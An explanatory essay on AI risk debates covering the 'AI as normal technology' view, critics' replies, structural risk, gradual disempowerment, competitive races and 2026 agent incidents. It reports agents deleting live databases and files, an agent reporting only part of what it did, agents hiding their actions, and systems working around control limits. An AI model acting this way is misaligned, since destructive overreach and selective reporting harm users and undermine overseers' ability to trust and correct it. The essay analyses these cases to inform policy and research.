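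They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that organisations would never let a system that took its orders too literally make important decisions, because they give a technology more responsibility only after it has behaved well with less. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

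This is a serious objection to the paperclip story, but it relies on people noticing the early failures. People would notice an agent robbing a shop, but an agent that cancels another team's meeting to book a room, and then reports only the booking, appears to have behaved well. In the tests of current agents, most of the harm was done by agents that finished their work, and an organisation that promotes agents for finishing work would promote those too. Replit's and PocketOS's agents already had access to the live databases they deleted.

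#### Races to the bottom

Competition could also lead companies to skip the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is an old problem with a known solution. Companies in steamboat travel, mining, meatpacking and early aviation saved money on safety because someone else bore the cost, and they stopped once regulators made them bear it themselves.

They see self-driving cars as an encouraging example. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and now leads the market, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Social media is their discouraging example, since market forces did not align revenue with the public good and regulators were slow to act. They suggest that the difference is partly how easily people can trace a harm to its cause. When a car hits someone, everyone knows whose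 car it was, but researchers still disagree about how social media's ranking systems affect users.

By this standard, side effects of office agents fall in between. The deletion of a database is easy to trace, but a colleague whose program stopped overnight may never learn that an agent stopped it, and then no one can be held responsible through the market or the courts.

#### Replies from people who expect faster change

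The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that the essay's reassurances no longer apply. But some of the reply's objections hold even if progress is slower.

The first criticism concerns who adopts AI. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at careful institutions, such as hospitals that buy a tool for predicting sepsis. The AI Futures Project thinks that the least careful users will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided that they should. The criticism is fair, though a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion gives it much less power than one who lets it prescribe.

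The group also expects limits on a system's power to fail once the system is clever enough to work around them. It compares this with espionage, where an agency needs good locks but must also worry about whether its staff are loyal. The group thinks control is valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, mainly because it allows time to find something better.

Finally, the group attacks the idea of a "speculative" risk. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word for a risk that might turn out to be zero once people know more, and contrast it with the risk of nuclear war. But forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. In early March 2020, some people thought a pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on several unproven assumptions. The essay's definition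 would also make the erosion of social trust speculative, though the essay treats it as a real concern.

This last objection is convincing about the definition. It doesn't show that catastrophe is likely or settle how much a government should spend on a risk whose size nobody can estimate.

#### What the 2026 incidents changed

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published a reassessment titled *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. It acknowledges that the original essay paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, as opposed to widespread use. It also says the essay overestimated how likely companies were to take basic precautions and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular areas, such as cybersecurity.

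The second admission damages the original argument, which relied on organisations to restrain systems they had not yet learned to trust. According to the reassessment, known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, didn't use them.

The newsletter also claims some success. The agents' behaviour came to light while they were still bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely, as one would expect if dangers appear gradually and give people time to respond. It is still unclear, as the newsletter says, whether companies will respond. The newsletter calls for laws that make companies liable for what their agents do and for standards on how companies govern themselves.

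The authors have moved somewhat closer to their critics' view. They now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will need new research as the agents improve. They still think extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

### Structural risk and gradual disempowerment

Some writers think machines and institutions can both be to blame. The AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk in an essay for Lawfare, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Explanations based on accidents or misuse focus on the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's error or a criminal's decision, while a structural explanation focuses on the pressures that made that step likely.

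AI can also change the pressures on institutions. For example, better sensors and data analysis could make it easier to find a country's hidden nuclear weapons. Its government might then fear losing the ability to retaliate, and prepare to launch them sooner in a crisis. The world would be more dangerous even though no AI system had failed and nobody had misused one.

Competition between AI companies can work similarly. Suppose two companies have each built a model that needs three more months of safety testing. The table shows hypothetical profits for one company.

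| | The other company tests | The other company releases now |
|---|---|---|
| This company tests | 5 | 1 |
| This company releases now | 8 | 3 |

Each company earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and earn 3, though each would have earned 5 if both had tested. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or wrong about the danger. A fine of 4 for releasing an untested model would reduce the bottom row to 4 and −1, making testing the better choice in both columns. A promise to test, with no penalty for breaking it, would not change the payoffs.

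Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Ordinary people have influence through votes and laws, but also because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, companies that replace their staff will outcompete those that don't. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies then has less reason to care what its citizens want, and those companies have more money to influence it. People could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system tries to take it.

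This argument applies the omitted-variables problem to a whole economy. When an economy relies on workers, the people in charge have a reason to keep them healthy and educated even if they don't care about them, just as the shop's owner has a reason to keep customers' trust. Once the economy no longer needs workers, their welfare becomes an omitted variable, like the fish pond.

The argument has two weak points. It requires AI to replace most human work, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. It also requires people to fail to protect themselves while they still have votes and property. Kulveit and colleagues reply that any country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't, which is a reason to expect difficulty but doesn't prove that people will fail.

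If the danger lies in human institutions, solving the technical problem would not be enough. *Alignment is not all you need* gives the example of an income for people who have lost their jobs to AI. The countries where AI companies are based might pay this income to their own citizens, but it is hard to imagine the United States sharing its wealth with Russia and China. The essay also warns that an efficient market could make things worse by replacing people before governments can react.

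Good institutions would not be enough either, because a government with excellent intentions could still give an AI system an incomplete objective. Flawed institutions and incomplete objectives are more dangerous together, since competition leads organisations to hand over tasks sooner and check the results less, which leaves more room for an incomplete objective to do damage. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* lists both the erosion of safety standards through competition and the loss of control over autonomous systems as risks.

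### What AI companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how strong the pressure is. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February, it removed the pledge from its safety policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company would behave this way if it believed it was in the situation shown in the table, where testing while the other company releases brings the lowest profit.

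In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor's report could still embarrass a company, and customers might care. But in the industries Narayanan and Kapoor describe, races ended when cutting corners began to cost companies money.

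Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that month for the industry to "pace the frontier", but the releases continued. By November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time. In the same month, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he thought a good future would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

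Executives who call for a slower race but keep competing most likely do so because none of them wants to slow down alone. Alternatively, they may think their current models are safe enough and worry only about later ones. According to Breakthrough Journal, some critics suspect that executives call for restraint because they want to spend less on a race that nobody can win. It is also impossible to tell from one company's change of policy how much harm competition causes, since nobody knows what the company would have built if it had kept its pledge.

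### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, observe that two contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. So more argument may not help much, but the two kinds of explanation lead to different predictions.

If institutions are the main cause of harm, AI systems should rarely do harm when a well-run organisation with decent aims gives them harmless requests. In the benchmarks, agents did damage even though the requests were harmless. But some of the benchmarks were run with permission checks switched off, which a careful organisation would keep on, so the results are only partial evidence against the argument.

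The Indian Express' *AI's real danger is not the future* describes a project in Bengaluru, India, that keeps digital records of old inscriptions. Claude Code was clearing a software cache when a misplaced quotation mark or similar error turned its command into one that deleted files. The agent didn't detect the error for four minutes, and its own safety system then blocked it twice when it tried to stop the command. The project lost about 15% of its records, including photographs of temples and hero stones.

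Nobody there had bad incentives, and the request was routine. Better regulation of AI companies might not have prevented the mistake. But the agent made a slip, so the case isn't evidence of an omitted value. The loss was also permanent partly because the backups were inadequate, and the organisation is now spending 1.5 million rupees on better ones.

An experiment could separate these causes more clearly. Researchers could give the same agents the same tasks, first with full access to a computer and then with only the access each task requires, backups, and a reviewer for irreversible actions. Any harm left in the second condition would be harm that good management can't prevent. Researchers could then keep the protections fixed and change how they train the model.

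The other test is whether better incentives remove the harm without any technical advance. Suppose a government made companies pay in full for whatever their agents damaged. If the companies then switched on controls they already had and the damage stopped, the institutional critics would be right about that kind of harm. If the companies paid and the damage continued, or if they withdrew the agents because they couldn't make them safe, preventing the damage would still require a technical advance.

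Whether laws and financial incentives are enough probably depends on the harm. A liability law might have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, if known controls would have stopped it. The maker of the health-care tool needed evidence of the problem rather than a fine. The charge on lorries works because the routing system already does exactly what the firm wants. A fine for deleted files gives a company a reason to prevent the deletions, but its engineers still have to work out how.
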